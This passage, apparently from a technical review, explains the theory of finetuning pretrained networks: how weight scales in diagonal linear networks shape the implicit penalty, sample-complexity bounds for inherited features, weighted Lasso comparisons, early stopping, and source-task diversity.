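The table applies the formula to the coefficients that Anguita and colleagues use when one input in ten matters. The pretrained coefficient is 3.16 for an input that the auxiliary task used and zero for one it did not, and the target coefficient is 3.16 for both. The ℓ-order is 1 for a penalty that favours sparse solutions and 2 for one that does not. A pretraining dependence of −1 means the strongest reuse. The last column is the penalty on the unused input divided by the penalty on the used one.

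| Setting | ℓ-order, used input | Pretraining dependence, used input | ℓ-order, unused input | Penalty ratio, unused to used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.001, λ = 0, ε = 0 | 1.89 | −0.89 | 1.14 | 15 |
| same, but λ = 0.99 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 1.16 | 26 |
| same, but λ = −0.99 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 1.09 | 2.7 |
| same, but c = 1 | 1.93 | −0.65 | 1.80 | 2.0 |
| same, but ε = 10 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 2.00 | 1.03 |

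A large overall scale weakens the influence of pretraining. When c is much larger than s, the square root is close to c, and every input has a head start of about 2(1 + λ)c whether or not the auxiliary task used it. A large readout scale has the same effect, because ε² adds the same amount to every head start. With ε = 10, the penalty on an unused input is only 3% larger than on a used one, so pretraining has almost no influence.

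The relative scale λ multiplies every input's head start by 1 + λ, apart from the ε² term. It can at most double the head starts but can shrink them almost to zero, so negative values of λ have a much larger effect than positive ones. Smaller head starts make the penalty more like ℓ1 for all inputs. They also reduce the advantage of inherited inputs, from a ratio of 15 to 2.7 in the table.

Shrinking the weights after pretraining has the same effect. If ε is zero, multiplying the first-layer weights by a factor a multiplies every head start by a², so a factor of 0.5 is equivalent to λ = −0.75 and a factor of 0.1 to λ = −0.99. In this model, Lippl and Lindsey's rescaling, applied after pretraining, has the same effect as Anguita and colleagues' relative scale, which is set before pretraining.

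Anguita and colleagues explain that, when λ is negative, the first layer stays comparatively small through pretraining. But with c = 0.001, the first conservation law allows the squared weights of the two layers to differ by at most 0.001, which is negligible next to a coefficient of 3.16. The head start shrinks because of the reset instead. When the two layers start at different sizes, both pathways grow during pretraining and share the coefficient. If the readout weights started larger, the first-layer weights of the two pathways end up with opposite signs. The reset adds these weights, so they partly cancel. At λ = −1, they are about 1.26 and −1.26, and their sum is zero.

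If the reset added the squares of the two weights, the head start would be |s| for every λ when c is tiny. So the effect of λ at small overall scales depends on a step that ordinary networks don't have. But when c is comparable to s, the imbalance leaves the first layer smaller, as the paper's explanation requires. Experiments are therefore a better way than this formula to find out whether the relative scale matters in deep networks.

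### Four regimes and the tasks they suit

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four finetuning regimes by the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence of the inputs that the auxiliary task used. They compared settings close to each regime on three target tasks.

| Regime | Settings that lead towards it | Target task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, ε near 0 | A few inputs, none of them used in the auxiliary task |
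| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | The same inputs as the auxiliary task |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | large c or large ε | None of the three |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | small c and ε, intermediate λ | A small subset of the auxiliary task's inputs |

In the rich, pretraining-independent regime, finetuning minimises the ℓ1 norm, as if the network had trained from scratch with tiny weights. This helps when the target is sparse and shares nothing with the auxiliary task, because the inherited features would bias the solution towards the wrong inputs. In the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime, finetuning minimises Σβ²/|s|, the same penalty as linear probing. This spreads the solution over all the inherited inputs, which suits a target task that needs all of them.

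In the lazy, pretraining-independent regime, the network minimises the ordinary ℓ2 norm and does not use the pretraining. This regime would suit a target that depends a little on nearly every input, but none of the three tasks had such a target. The rich, pretraining-dependent regime is the nested feature selection of Lippl and Lindsey, in which the network favours the inputs it learned to use in pretraining but uses only a few of them.

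These labels apply to each input separately. An input that the auxiliary task did not use has a pretraining dependence of zero, so it can only lie between the two pretraining-independent regimes.

### Why full reuse and full sparsity exclude each other

No choice of the three scales gives both an ℓ-order of 1 and a pretraining dependence of −1 (Anguita and colleagues, Proposition 5.1). This is because pretraining can change the penalty only by changing the head start, and the effect of the head start depends on the ℓ-order.

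Since doubling both β and h doubles the penalty, raising h alone by one per cent must change it by 1 − ℓ-order per cent. If D is the percentage by which h rises when the pretrained coefficient rises by one per cent, then

pretraining dependence = −(ℓ-order − 1)·D.

D lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when c and ε are both small, and it falls towards 0 when either is large. By the formula, the dependence is 0 whenever the ℓ-order is 1, and it is −1 only when the ℓ-order is 2 and D is 1. In the first table, the row with c = 1 has a D of 0.70 and an ℓ-order of 1.93, which gives a dependence of −0.65. That setting has lost reuse without gaining sparsity, so it is worse than a point on the trade-off line where D is 1.

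When the target coefficient is large enough for the penalty to favour sparsity, the penalty depends only logarithmically on the head start, so changing the head start by a few per cent makes almost no difference.

Large differences in head start can still matter when the dependence is weak. With λ = −0.99, the dependence of a used input is only −0.23, but its head start is about 1,600 times that of an unused input, and the penalty on the unused input is still 2.7 times that on the used one. In the intermediate regime, training can therefore select among inherited inputs without treating them like new ones.

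### From the penalty to the error

The penalty determines which solution finetuning finds, but not how far that solution is from the truth. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for finding the typical behaviour of very large random systems. They let the number of inputs d and the number of target examples n grow with the ratio α = n/d fixed.

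In this limit, the problem of estimating thousands of coefficients at once reduces to estimating a single one. The learner sees the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise and chooses the estimate b that minimises

(observed value − b)²/(2t) + P(b),

where P is the finetuning penalty and t sets how much weight the penalty gets. The noise represents the errors in all the other coefficients, which affect this one because a limited sample can't fully separate the inputs. If the target labels are noise-free, two conditions determine the unknowns. The variance of the noise is p/α, where p is the mean squared error per coefficient, and t takes the value at which the estimate moves on average by α when the observed value moves by 1. Since p depends on the noise and the noise on p, a computer usually has to solve the equations by repeated substitution.

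The conditions can be solved by hand for the ℓ2 penalty because the estimate is always a fixed fraction of the observed value. The second condition makes this fraction α. If S is the average squared true coefficient, the error is p = (1 − α)²S + α²·(p/α), which gives p = (1 − α)S. The factor 1 − α is the same 1 − n/d that appeared in the earlier sections for training from scratch on isotropic inputs. For the finetuning penalty, the same conditions average over used and unused inputs, whose head starts differ.

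The replica method is not rigorous in general, although mathematicians have since confirmed its formulas for some penalties, including ℓ1. Anguita and colleagues checked their predictions against simulations of diagonal networks with 5,000 inputs, using 50 to 2,500 target examples and 14 random seeds, and the simulations followed the predicted curves. The simulated networks started finetuning from the weights that perfect pretraining would produce according to the theory, so the comparison tests the theory of finetuning but not the pretraining stage.

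### Overlap, sparsity and the error curves

In all the main comparisons, the auxiliary task depends on about 500 of the 5,000 inputs, chosen at random. Anguita and colleagues varied one scale at a time, starting from c = 0.001, λ = 0 and ε = 0.

The first comparison was between a target that used the same 500 inputs as the auxiliary task and one that used 500 others. Lowering c and ε widened the gap between the two error curves, so the network gained more from the overlap, while lowering λ narrowed the gap. In the lazy, pretraining-dependent limit, if the network uses only the 500 inherited inputs, finetuning is a regression on those inputs, and 250 examples halve the initial error. With an ordinary ℓ2 penalty on all 5,000 inputs, the same 250 examples reduce it by only 5%.

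A second comparison used targets that shared no inputs with the auxiliary task and depended on either 10% (sparse) or 90% (dense) of all the inputs. Smaller values of c and ε gave the network a larger advantage on the sparse target. With large values, it learned sparse and dense targets about equally well.

The last comparison tested nested tasks, in which the target used either all 500 auxiliary inputs or only 50 of them. Lowering λ increased the error on the target that used all 500 and reduced it on the one that used 50. λ made no difference when c or ε was very large. The same change of scale can therefore help one target task and harm another, even though both use only inherited features.

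Part of the difference between these two targets comes from the size of their coefficients. The design keeps the norm of the target vector fixed, so the coefficients are about 10 for a target with 50 inputs and about 3.16 for a target with 500. Larger coefficients make the penalty favor sparsity more, even at the same scale. At λ = 0, the ℓ-order is 1.64 for a coefficient of 10 and 1.89 for a coefficient of 3.16. Setting λ to −0.99 lowers the ℓ-order for the coefficient of 10 to 1.18.

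Most of this analysis assumes at least as many auxiliary examples as inputs, so that pretraining recovers the auxiliary coefficients exactly. With fewer examples, the formula for h still holds, but with the coefficients pretraining learned in place of the true ones. Relevant inputs that pretraining missed get almost no head start, and irrelevant inputs that it used by mistake do get one. Here, a small overall scale c makes pretraining itself favour sparse solutions, which helps it find the relevant inputs, and also keeps the head starts of used and unused inputs far apart. The relative scale doesn't affect pretraining, so it can't correct errors made there.

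### Rescaling the weights before finetuning

Lippl and Lindsey changed the regime after pretraining by rescaling the weights. In their diagonal networks, finetuning benefited from a sparser nested target only after they had shrunk the weights. The rescaled networks also placed less of their solution on the 40 auxiliary inputs, as the trade-off between sparsity and reuse predicts.

In the teacher-student experiments with ReLU networks, the unscaled weights were already in the nested regime. Multiplying them by 10 produced lazy training, with no preference for a sparse subset of the auxiliary features. Multiplying them by 0.1 produced a rich regime that lost most of the benefit of pretraining on the right features. The useful scaling factor therefore differs between two small architectures trained on similar tasks.

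They then pretrained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 98 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The target task was to tell apart the two remaining categories, which they drew at random for each run. Multiplying the weights by a factor below 1 before finetuning improved accuracy. They also finetuned networks pretrained on the much larger ImageNet on CIFAR-100 or another image benchmark, STL-10. They tried only a factor of 0.5 on these networks, and it helped in every case, though by varying amounts. The differences were clearer when the target task had two categories instead of the full set.

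A *Vision Transformer* splits an image into patches and processes them with the architecture used for language models. Pretraining made this network more accurate than training it from scratch, but scaling its weights up or down before finetuning lowered its accuracy. Lippl and Lindsey suggest that it was already in the nested regime without rescaling.

### Measuring reuse inside a deep network

To check that explanation, they had to recognise nested feature selection in networks whose features nobody can list. They used two measures of the *representation*, the table of a layer's outputs for a set of inputs.

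The *participation ratio* estimates how many dimensions the representation uses. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its principal components, the ratio is

(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

Ten uncorrelated units with equal variance give 10. Two components with variances 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because almost all the variation lies along one of them.

The *effective number of shared dimensions* compares two representations of the same inputs. For centred tables X and Y, it is

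tr(YᵀXXᵀY)·tr(XᵀX)·tr(YᵀY) / [tr(XᵀXXᵀX)·tr(YᵀYYᵀY)],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If X contains ten uncorrelated units of equal variance and Y contains five of them, the result is 5. If Y contains five units that are uncorrelated with all ten, it is 0.

In nested feature selection, the network discards some dimensions during finetuning and inherits nearly all of those it keeps. The participation ratio should therefore fall, and the number of shared dimensions should nearly equal the ratio after finetuning. The ReLU networks in the nested regime followed this pattern. A falling participation ratio alone isn't enough to identify nested feature selection, because the ratio also falls in rich networks that make little use of pretraining.

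ResNet-18 followed the pattern only after Lippl and Lindsey shrank its weights, which supports their explanation of why rescaling improved its accuracy. In the Vision Transformer, smaller weights reduced the participation ratio but also sharply reduced the number of shared dimensions, apparently because they pushed the network past nested selection and towards learning new features. Both measures describe a representation as a whole, so they can't show that a network selected particular useful features.

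### Changing the scales before pretraining

Anguita and colleagues tested deep-network counterparts of all three scales on the same CIFAR-100 task, with 50 random choices of the two target categories according to the main text. For the relative scale, they multiplied the weights in the first layer and the first three of the four stages of a ResNet-18 by a factor κ before pretraining. They multiplied all the weights before pretraining for the overall scale, and the last layer's weights after pretraining for the readout scale.

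Accuracy on the target task was higher with κ below 1 (a negative λ) and lower with a larger overall scale. A smaller readout scale helped only when the number of target examples was intermediate. In all three experiments, the participation ratio and the shared dimensions moved towards the pattern of nested selection as the scale decreased. Rescaling the weights between pretraining and finetuning also helped, but the best factors differed from those of Lippl and Lindsey. Anguita and colleagues attribute this to different training settings.

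The benefit of a small κ survived several changes to the experiment:

- With SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the source of the two target categories, a small κ still helped. Pretraining beat training from scratch at intermediate sample sizes for every κ, although the gain appeared smaller than on CIFAR-100, perhaps because house numbers share fewer features with the pretraining images.
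- With the Adam optimiser, and a penalty during finetuning that pulled the weights back towards their starting values, the trend was the same but slightly weaker.
- When 60 categories served for pretraining and 40 for finetuning, a smaller κ again gave better results.

Anguita and colleagues also ran a test outside vision. They pretrained a Transformer with one hidden layer to add and to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 33, 145 or 194, with a separate output for each of the six tasks. They then finetuned it on addition with nine divisors: the original three, three that shared prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97), and three that did not (49, 127 and 169). Over 25 random seeds, shrinking the initial weights of the embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a vector, generally lowered the error. Divisors with only new prime factors were noticeably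 harder than the others, which fits the idea that the network reuses features tied to the prime factors.

Both papers present their deep-network accuracies as plotted curves, which show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size. The agreement with the theory may also be weaker than it looks. Multiplying the early layers by a κ below 1 reduces the overall scale along with the relative scale, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement. The theory predicts that a more negative λ helps if the target uses a small subset of the inherited features and hurts if it uses all of them. Anguita and colleagues did not control the sparsity or the overlap of the image tasks, so an improvement can't confirm that prediction. They suggest this lack of control as one reason for the discrepancies between the theory and the ResNet results.

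ResNets also use *batch normalisation*, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a standard size. If a layer's output goes through batch normalisation, halving the layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the gradient for those weights. The same learning rate then changes them by four times as much relative to their size. Shrinking the weights may therefore improve finetuning partly because it acts like a larger learning rate in those layers. This effect does not occur in the diagonal model.

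A more direct test would measure whether the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence of a large network change with scale as the theory predicts. Anguita and colleagues list this as an open question. They suggest it might be tested with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if a training example had more or less weight.

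## How many samples an inherited set of features saves

The replica calculation in the previous section predicts the typical error of finetuning. Declèves and colleagues derived explicit bounds on how many target examples finetuning needs to find the relevant inputs when pretraining has already found some of them.

### A partial guess

The target is a linear function of d inputs, of which only s have non-zero coefficients. (In this section s is a count, not a pretrained coefficient.) Finetuning starts from pretrained coefficients. A non-zero pretrained coefficient is a guess that the input matters and that its true coefficient has the same sign. The true coefficient may still be a very different size, for example ten times larger.

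Let m be the number of relevant inputs that finetuning still has to learn, either because pretraining missed them or because it gave them the wrong sign. Let f be the number of *false features*, inputs with a non-zero pretrained coefficient but no effect on the target.

When k out of N Gaussian inputs are relevant, recovery takes on the order of k log(N/k) examples without prior knowledge, and on the order of k if the relevant inputs are known in advance (*The sample complexity of weighted sparse approximation*, 2015). For 100 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 460 examples versus 100, ignoring constant factors. With a partly correct guess about which inputs are relevant, the number of examples needed should fall between the two.

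### The weighted Lasso as a benchmark

The *Lasso* is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty. The *weighted Lasso* uses the guess openly by penalising the inherited inputs less. It minimises

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ·[Σ_new |βᵢ| + (1/w)·Σ_inherited |βᵢ|],

where y holds the labels, X the inputs, λ sets the overall penalty and w ≥ 1 sets how strongly the guess counts. The idea is older than its use for finetuning. *Recovering Compressively Sampled Signals Using Partial Support Information* (2010) describes an earlier experiment on signals made of a few frequencies, in which knowing some of the frequencies reduced the number of measurements by exactly the number known.

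Declèves and colleagues chose w without using the true answer, from the numbers of inherited and new inputs alone. Leaving out the constants for the confidence level, w² is the logarithm of the number of new inputs divided by the logarithm of the number of inherited ones. With 90 inherited inputs and 9,910 others, w is about 1.4, so the inherited inputs get a penalty only 30% lighter. The number of examples needed is then on the order of

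(relevant inputs missed) × log(new inputs) + (relevant inputs inherited) × log(inherited inputs),

and it grows further if the noise is large compared with the smallest true coefficient. With 10 relevant inputs missed and 90 inherited, this is about 497, compared with 921 if every relevant input cost log d. The inherited inputs still cost log 90 each because the method has to check them for false features. Someone who knew that there were none could drop their penalty, and the count would fall to about 180.

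Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining and the Lasso*, built a practical version. They fit one Lasso to all the data, then a separate one for each group, with a heavier penalty on inputs that the first model left out. The second fit also starts from a fraction of the first model's predictions, so it inherits coefficient values as well as the choice of inputs. They tested the method on 714 patients with one of three cancers, using 2,000 gene measurements to predict how long each patient stayed free of disease. For the 72 patients with pancreatic cancer, the pretrained model ranked pairs of test patients correctly 76% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained on that cancer alone and 52% for a single model trained on all three. For prostate cancer, it only matched the separate model, at 67%. The test set was a fifth of the patients and probably included about 14 with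 pancreatic cancer, so the large gain is uncertain.

Craig and colleagues found that it was important to inherit both the coefficient values and the choice of inputs. Okajima and Obuchi (2024), in *Transfer Learning in ℓ1 Regularized Regression*, used the replica method to study the two separately and found that inheriting one works nearly as well as inheriting both. The values mattered more with 0.2 target examples per input, and the choice of inputs mattered more with 0.6. The values are unusually informative in Okajima and Obuchi's model because the shared inputs have identical coefficients in every dataset. The guess in Declèves and colleagues' analysis contains only the choice of inputs and their signs.

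### What finetuning does with inherited signs

Ordinary finetuning has no weights w to set. Declèves and colleagues studied finetuning in a diagonal linear network with one pathway per input, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, starting from the pretrained coefficients. They set the conserved difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² to 2μ for every input, then let μ shrink to zero with the pretrained coefficients fixed, as if pretraining had started from tiny weights.

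In this limit, finetuning ends at the solution that fits the data and minimises

R(β) = Σ_new |βᵢ| + Σ_inherited (|βᵢ| − sign(βᵢ⁰)·βᵢ),

where βᵢ⁰ is the pretrained coefficient. A new input adds the usual ℓ1 penalty. An inherited input adds nothing if it keeps its pretrained sign, however large its coefficient becomes, and 2|βᵢ| if the sign reverses.

In the earlier example with 2a + b = 2, the sign of the pretrained b changes where finetuning ends. If the pretrained coefficients are (0, 1), finetuning ends at (0, 2), where the penalty is zero. If they are (0, −1), the penalty at (0, 2) would be 4, so finetuning ends at (1, 0), where the penalty is 1. The network from the earlier sections, which resets its output to zero before finetuning, ends near (0, 2) in both cases.

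The rescaled penalty on an inherited feature vanishes only in the limit as μ goes to 0. For small but finite μ, the paper's correction terms depend on the size of the pretrained coefficient. If μ is 10⁻⁶ and the target needs a coefficient of 3, the penalty before rescaling is about 0.65 for a pretrained coefficient of 1, 7 for a pretrained coefficient of 0.01, 22 for a new input and 44 for a pretrained coefficient of −1. A very small inherited coefficient therefore removes only part of the penalty.

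### The count without noise

If the labels contain no noise, the inputs are independent and Gaussian, and the number of target examples n satisfies

n ≥ C·(s + f + m·log d + log(1/δ)),

then finetuning recovers the target coefficients exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

With d = 10,000, s = 100 and no false features, the main terms add up to 100 + 10 × 9.2, or about 192, if 10 relevant inputs are left to learn. If pretraining found none of the 100, they add up to about 1,020. Each relevant input that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign accounts for about ten examples in total, while each false feature adds one. By this count, a guess with 90 correct features could include more than 800 false ones before it became worse than no guess.

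The comparison probably overstates the saving, because both figures come from upper bounds. The sharper count for learning from scratch was about 460 samples. Compared with that, using 192 samples saves somewhat more than half, not four fifths.

The proof shows where each term comes from. Any other solution that fits the data differs from the true one by a vector h with Xh = 0. Switching to the other solution lowers the penalty by at most twice the total size of h on the m unlearned inputs and raises it by the total size of h on inputs that are neither relevant nor inherited. The other solution can therefore be chosen over the true one only if h is concentrated on those m inputs. A theorem from *Recovery Analysis for Weighted ℓ1-Minimization Using a Null Space Property* (2014) rules this out for random Gaussian inputs once n is large enough. The s + f relevant or inherited inputs need about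 one example each because the penalty hardly restricts them.

### The order of learning when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, a solution that fits every example also fits the noise, so Declèves and colleagues studied the whole training path rather than only its end. They used a description that Pesme and Flammarion (2023) worked out for training from zero in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*.

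In the limit of small μ, each input has a score between −1 and 1. The input's coefficient can be positive only while the score is 1 and negative only while the score is −1. The score changes at a rate set by the input's correlation with the part of the labels that the network has not yet fitted. The coefficients stay constant until some score reaches 1 or −1, and the network then jumps to the best fit that satisfies these constraints.

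In Pesme and Flammarion's two-input example, the true coefficients are (−0.2, 2) and the inputs are correlated. When training starts from zero, the coefficients jump to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first input's coefficient initially has the wrong sign, then returns to zero, and becomes negative only after the input's score has fallen from 1 to −1.

Finetuning differs in the starting scores, which are 1 or −1 for inherited inputs, according to their pretrained signs, and 0 for the rest. The path then goes through these stages:

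- The network immediately refits the inherited inputs, keeping their signs. Relevant inputs with the right sign get new coefficients, and those with the wrong sign drop to zero.
- The scores of the remaining relevant inputs move towards their correct ends. An input that pretraining missed has to travel a distance of 1, and one with the wrong sign a distance of 2.
- Irrelevant inputs also move, because in a finite sample they correlate with the unfitted labels by chance.

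The outcome depends on whether the relevant inputs that pretraining missed enter before the irrelevant ones. Suppose that all 100 relevant coefficients equal 1, pretraining found 90 of them with the right signs, and noise is negligible. With 400 examples, the score of a missed input moves at an average speed of about 0.78, and the fastest score among the 9,900 irrelevant inputs moves at about 0.56. With 200 examples, the speeds are about 0.55 and 0.66, so an irrelevant input is likely to enter first. Each relevant input that enters reduces the unfitted part of the labels, which slows the irrelevant scores further.

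The guarantee for noisy labels requires that the true coefficients lie within a constant factor of one another and that the noise is not too strong. The number of examples must be at least on the order of

s + f + m² + m·f + m·log d.

With high probability, the path then reaches a point where every relevant input has entered and no new irrelevant one has. At that point, the error in the coefficients is at most on the order of σ·√((s + f)/n), where σ is the noise level. Least squares using only the relevant and inherited inputs would give an error of the same order.

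Declèves and colleagues conjecture that the terms m² and m·f are artefacts of the proof. The training path depends on the data, so they bounded the scores' speeds for every state it might visit. Each unlearned input can be in or out, and each false feature can be out or in with either sign, which makes 2^m·3^f states. Making the bounds hold for all of them at once adds m + f to the logarithm, which is multiplied by m, giving m² + m·f. The noiseless bound avoids these terms because it concerns only the end of training.

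For d = 10,000, s = 100, correct inherited signs and no false features, the counts without constants are:

| Relevant inputs left to learn | Finetuning, no noise | Finetuning, noise and early stopping | Weighted Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 192 | 292 | 497 |
| 30 | 376 | 1,276 | 574 |
| 100 (none inherited) | 1,021 | 11,021 | 921 |

When few inputs are left to learn, the bound for finetuning is lower than the bound for the weighted Lasso, which includes a logarithmic factor for every inherited input. In the last row, the bound for noisy finetuning is not useful because it exceeds the number of inputs, and ordinary least squares could determine all the coefficients from that many examples.

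### When to stop

When training starts from tiny weights, stopping earlier acts like a larger Lasso penalty and gives a sparser model. Berthier (2025) proved in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* that the average of the coefficients up to a given time approximately solves a Lasso problem whose penalty shrinks as training continues. In the limit of tiny weights, the match is exact if each Lasso coefficient, divided by the penalty, only rises or only falls as the penalty shrinks. This was true in 76% of 1,000 small random problems.

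Stopping too late can greatly raise the test loss. In a simulation by Declèves and colleagues with 300 inputs, 40 of them relevant, and 220 examples, the test loss was lowest after 33 jumps. By the end of the path it was more than 2,000 times higher, and 297 inputs had non-zero coefficients.

The stopping rule examines the next input whose score is about to reach an end of its range. If pretraining had not already marked that input as relevant, the rule compares the input's current speed with a threshold, the largest speed an irrelevant input would plausibly reach by chance. Training continues if the speed is above the threshold and stops otherwise. In a small test with 32 inputs, 6 were relevant, and pretraining had missed 4 of those. These 4 came up first, and all had speeds above the threshold. The next candidate was irrelevant, and training stopped because its speed was 0.0068, below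 the threshold of 0.0138.

The threshold depends on m + f, which nobody knows in advance. If an upper bound B replaces m + f, the requirement becomes s + f + m·B + m·log d. In the main example with 10 inputs left to learn, B = 20 requires about 390 examples. Only B = d is always safe, and it requires more than 100,000.

Declèves and colleagues also compared the rule with the weighted Lasso on 260 inputs, 20 of them relevant, and 140 examples, with no false features. Finetuning usually recovered exactly the right inputs when few were missing, but its success rate fell sharply as more were missing, because the rule stopped too early. The weighted Lasso's success rate fell more gradually. Both methods used settings from the theory, so tuning could change the results.

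### False features that stay

The stopped network can keep false features it inherited, and a larger sample does not generally prevent this. Once the model includes the relevant inputs, the best coefficient for a false feature is noise, and its sign matches the inherited one about half the time. When the signs match, keeping the feature adds no penalty. More examples shrink the coefficient but don't change the odds that its sign matches.

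For the same reason, the stopping rule ignores inherited inputs. An inherited input that has just dropped out may have a score very close to 1 or −1, so it can return almost immediately even if its speed is no greater than expected by chance. If such returns triggered the stopping rule, training would end before the missing inputs had entered.

The weighted Lasso still penalises inherited inputs, though less heavily, and removes the false ones when there are enough examples. Without noise, finetuning also removes them, because the only solution it can reach gives them zero weight. With noise, they mainly add to the error. If there are 100 relevant inputs, 50 false ones raise the bound on the squared error by half. A later section covers the misleading cues that real networks inherit.

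### Keeping the predictor or resetting it

The models of Lippl and Lindsey and of Anguita and colleagues reset the output to zero, so inheriting the wrong sign for an input does no harm. A network that keeps its predictor has to learn that input again.

The reset also makes nested feature selection possible. A network that keeps its predictor is not biased toward using only a few of its inherited features, because any coefficient with the right sign incurs no penalty. Suppose it inherits 100 features out of 10,000 inputs and the target uses 10 of them. Without noise, it needs 10 + 90 = 100 examples, almost as many as the 102 needed by a network that inherits nothing. The weighted Lasso needs about 10 × log 100, or 46.

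Replacing the last layer before finetuning, as is common in image classification, is closer to the reset model, while continuing to train a language model on new text without replacing its output layer is closer to the model that keeps its predictor.

### What the bounds assume

The inputs are independent and Gaussian. Correlated inputs would make the scores harder to control, because an irrelevant input that resembles a missing relevant one would move almost as fast as the relevant one. The results for noisy labels hold in the limit where the difference between the layers goes to zero, and Declèves and colleagues have no bounds for a finite difference.

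The analysis also doesn't model pretraining. It takes the pretrained coefficients as given, and assumes they are independent of the target data and exactly zero for every input outside the guess. Real pretraining on noisy data can leave small non-zero coefficients almost everywhere. If all of them counted as inherited, f would be nearly d and the bound would show no saving. A finite μ reduces this problem, because a coefficient much smaller than μ behaves almost like zero. The number of samples saved would then depend on how clearly pretraining separates the inputs it needs from the rest.

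## The amount and variety of auxiliary and target data

The sample counts in the previous section are for a fixed inherited guess. The quality of that guess depends on how many auxiliary examples there are and how many different features their labels involve.

### Many source tasks with the same features

A deep linear network trained on a single source task from tiny initial weights ends up with only one feature, but training on several source tasks can give it more. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) calculated how much data this takes when all the tasks share k features, each a linear function of the d input numbers.

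There are T source tasks with n₁ examples each, and every task combines the k features with its own k output weights. The learner fits the features and all the output weights together on the source data. It then freezes the features and fits k new output weights to n₂ target examples, which is linear probing. If the label noise has variance σ², the expected error beyond that of the true function is at most a constant times

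σ²·[k·d·log(κn₁)/(c·n₁·T) + k/n₂],

apart from a small term for the confidence level. The first part is the error in the shared features. They consist of k·d numbers, and all n₁·T source examples help to estimate them. The second part is the error in the k output weights, which only the target examples can reduce. The constant κ compares the largest and smallest variance of the inputs, and c measures how well the source inputs cover the directions in which the target inputs vary. If the source inputs have only a tenth of the target's variance in some direction, c is 0.1 and the first part is ten times larger.

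With 1,000 inputs and 10 shared features, the features consist of 10,000 numbers, and 50 source tasks with 2,000 examples each provide 100,000 examples. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the first part of the bound is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1, in units of σ². With 100 target examples, the second part is also 0.1, so the total is 0.2. Training from scratch has an error of about d/n₂ and would need 5,000 target examples to match this. Ten times more source data would lower the total to 0.11, but no amount of source data could bring it below 0.1. The logarithm is about 7.6 here, so including it means the bound requires several times more source data for the same error.

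The theorem assumes at least 2k source tasks, at least 2k inputs, and no more target examples than each source task has. Under these conditions, the bound never exceeds d/n₂, ignoring constants and the logarithm, so the theorem does not cover negative transfer.

Du and colleagues cite an earlier bound whose source term shrinks only like 1/√T, where T is the number of source tasks, so more examples per source task do not help. The bound assumes only that the source and target tasks are drawn at random from one population. Under that assumption alone the rate can't improve, because a few tasks may reveal little about the population even if the learner measures each one precisely. Du and colleagues added conditions on what the source tasks cover. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) proves both upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a shared linear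 representation, but in a narrower setting where inputs vary equally in all directions for every task.

### Task diversity

The most important condition is *task diversity*, which roughly means that the source tasks together use every shared feature about equally strongly. Diversity can be measured from the matrix whose columns are the output weights of the T source tasks. Its squared singular values show how strongly the tasks as a group use each direction in the feature space. If every column has length 1, these k values add up to T, so their average is T/k. Du and colleagues require the smallest to be of the order of this average.

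Here are three sets of ten source tasks that share two features:

| Output weights of the ten tasks | Squared singular values | Smallest, divided by the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| five with (1, 0), five with (0, 1) | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| five with (0.995, 0.1), five with (0.995, −0.1) | 9.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 |
| ten with (1, 0) | 10 and 0 | 0 |

The last column is ν, which Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) use in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* for source tasks with yes-or-no labels. The source part of their error bound is proportional to 1/ν, so it is 50 times larger for the middle row than for the top one. Since that part shrinks with the square root of the amount of source data, offsetting the factor of 50 takes 2,500 times as many source examples.

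In the bottom row, the second feature doesn't transfer at all. The source labels don't depend on it, so a representation with the correct first feature and an arbitrary second one fits any amount of source data perfectly. If the target needs the second feature, a probe on the frozen representation has a minimum error that more target data can't reduce either. The same happens in the larger example if the 50 source tasks use only nine of the ten features. The representation then misses a tenth of the squared length of a target that uses all ten equally, which is the quantity m from the regression formula for linear probing.

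Tripuraneni and colleagues extended the definition to nonlinear outputs and other loss functions. Their version uses the extra error on a task when a learner has a representation h′ instead of the true one and refits the best possible output layer on it. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every possible h′, the worst-case extra error among the target tasks of interest is at most the average extra error on the source tasks divided by ν, plus ε. This condition lets the learner draw conclusions about the targets from the errors on the source tasks, which are the only errors it can observe.

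By this definition, diversity is relative to a set of targets. Ten copies of the task (1, 0) are enough for the target (2, 0) but useless for (0, 1). Having many source tasks is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. A single classification task with many categories can also provide the variety. Du and colleagues note that their results carry over to this case if the categories' output weights are diverse, and the bound does not depend on the number of categories. This may help explain why ImageNet, whose usual version has a thousand categories, has been such a useful auxiliary task.

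Pretraining can help even when the tasks share many features. When Du and colleagues replaced the limit of k features with a penalty on the size of the weights, their bound depended on the *intrinsic rank* of the source tasks. This is the square of the sum of the singular values of the tasks' coefficient matrix, divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal singular values give an intrinsic rank of 10. A hundred that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on give about 16, because the small ones add little. Pretraining improves the bound if the intrinsic rank is much smaller than the effective number of input dimensions, which is 1,000 for 1,000 isotropic inputs.

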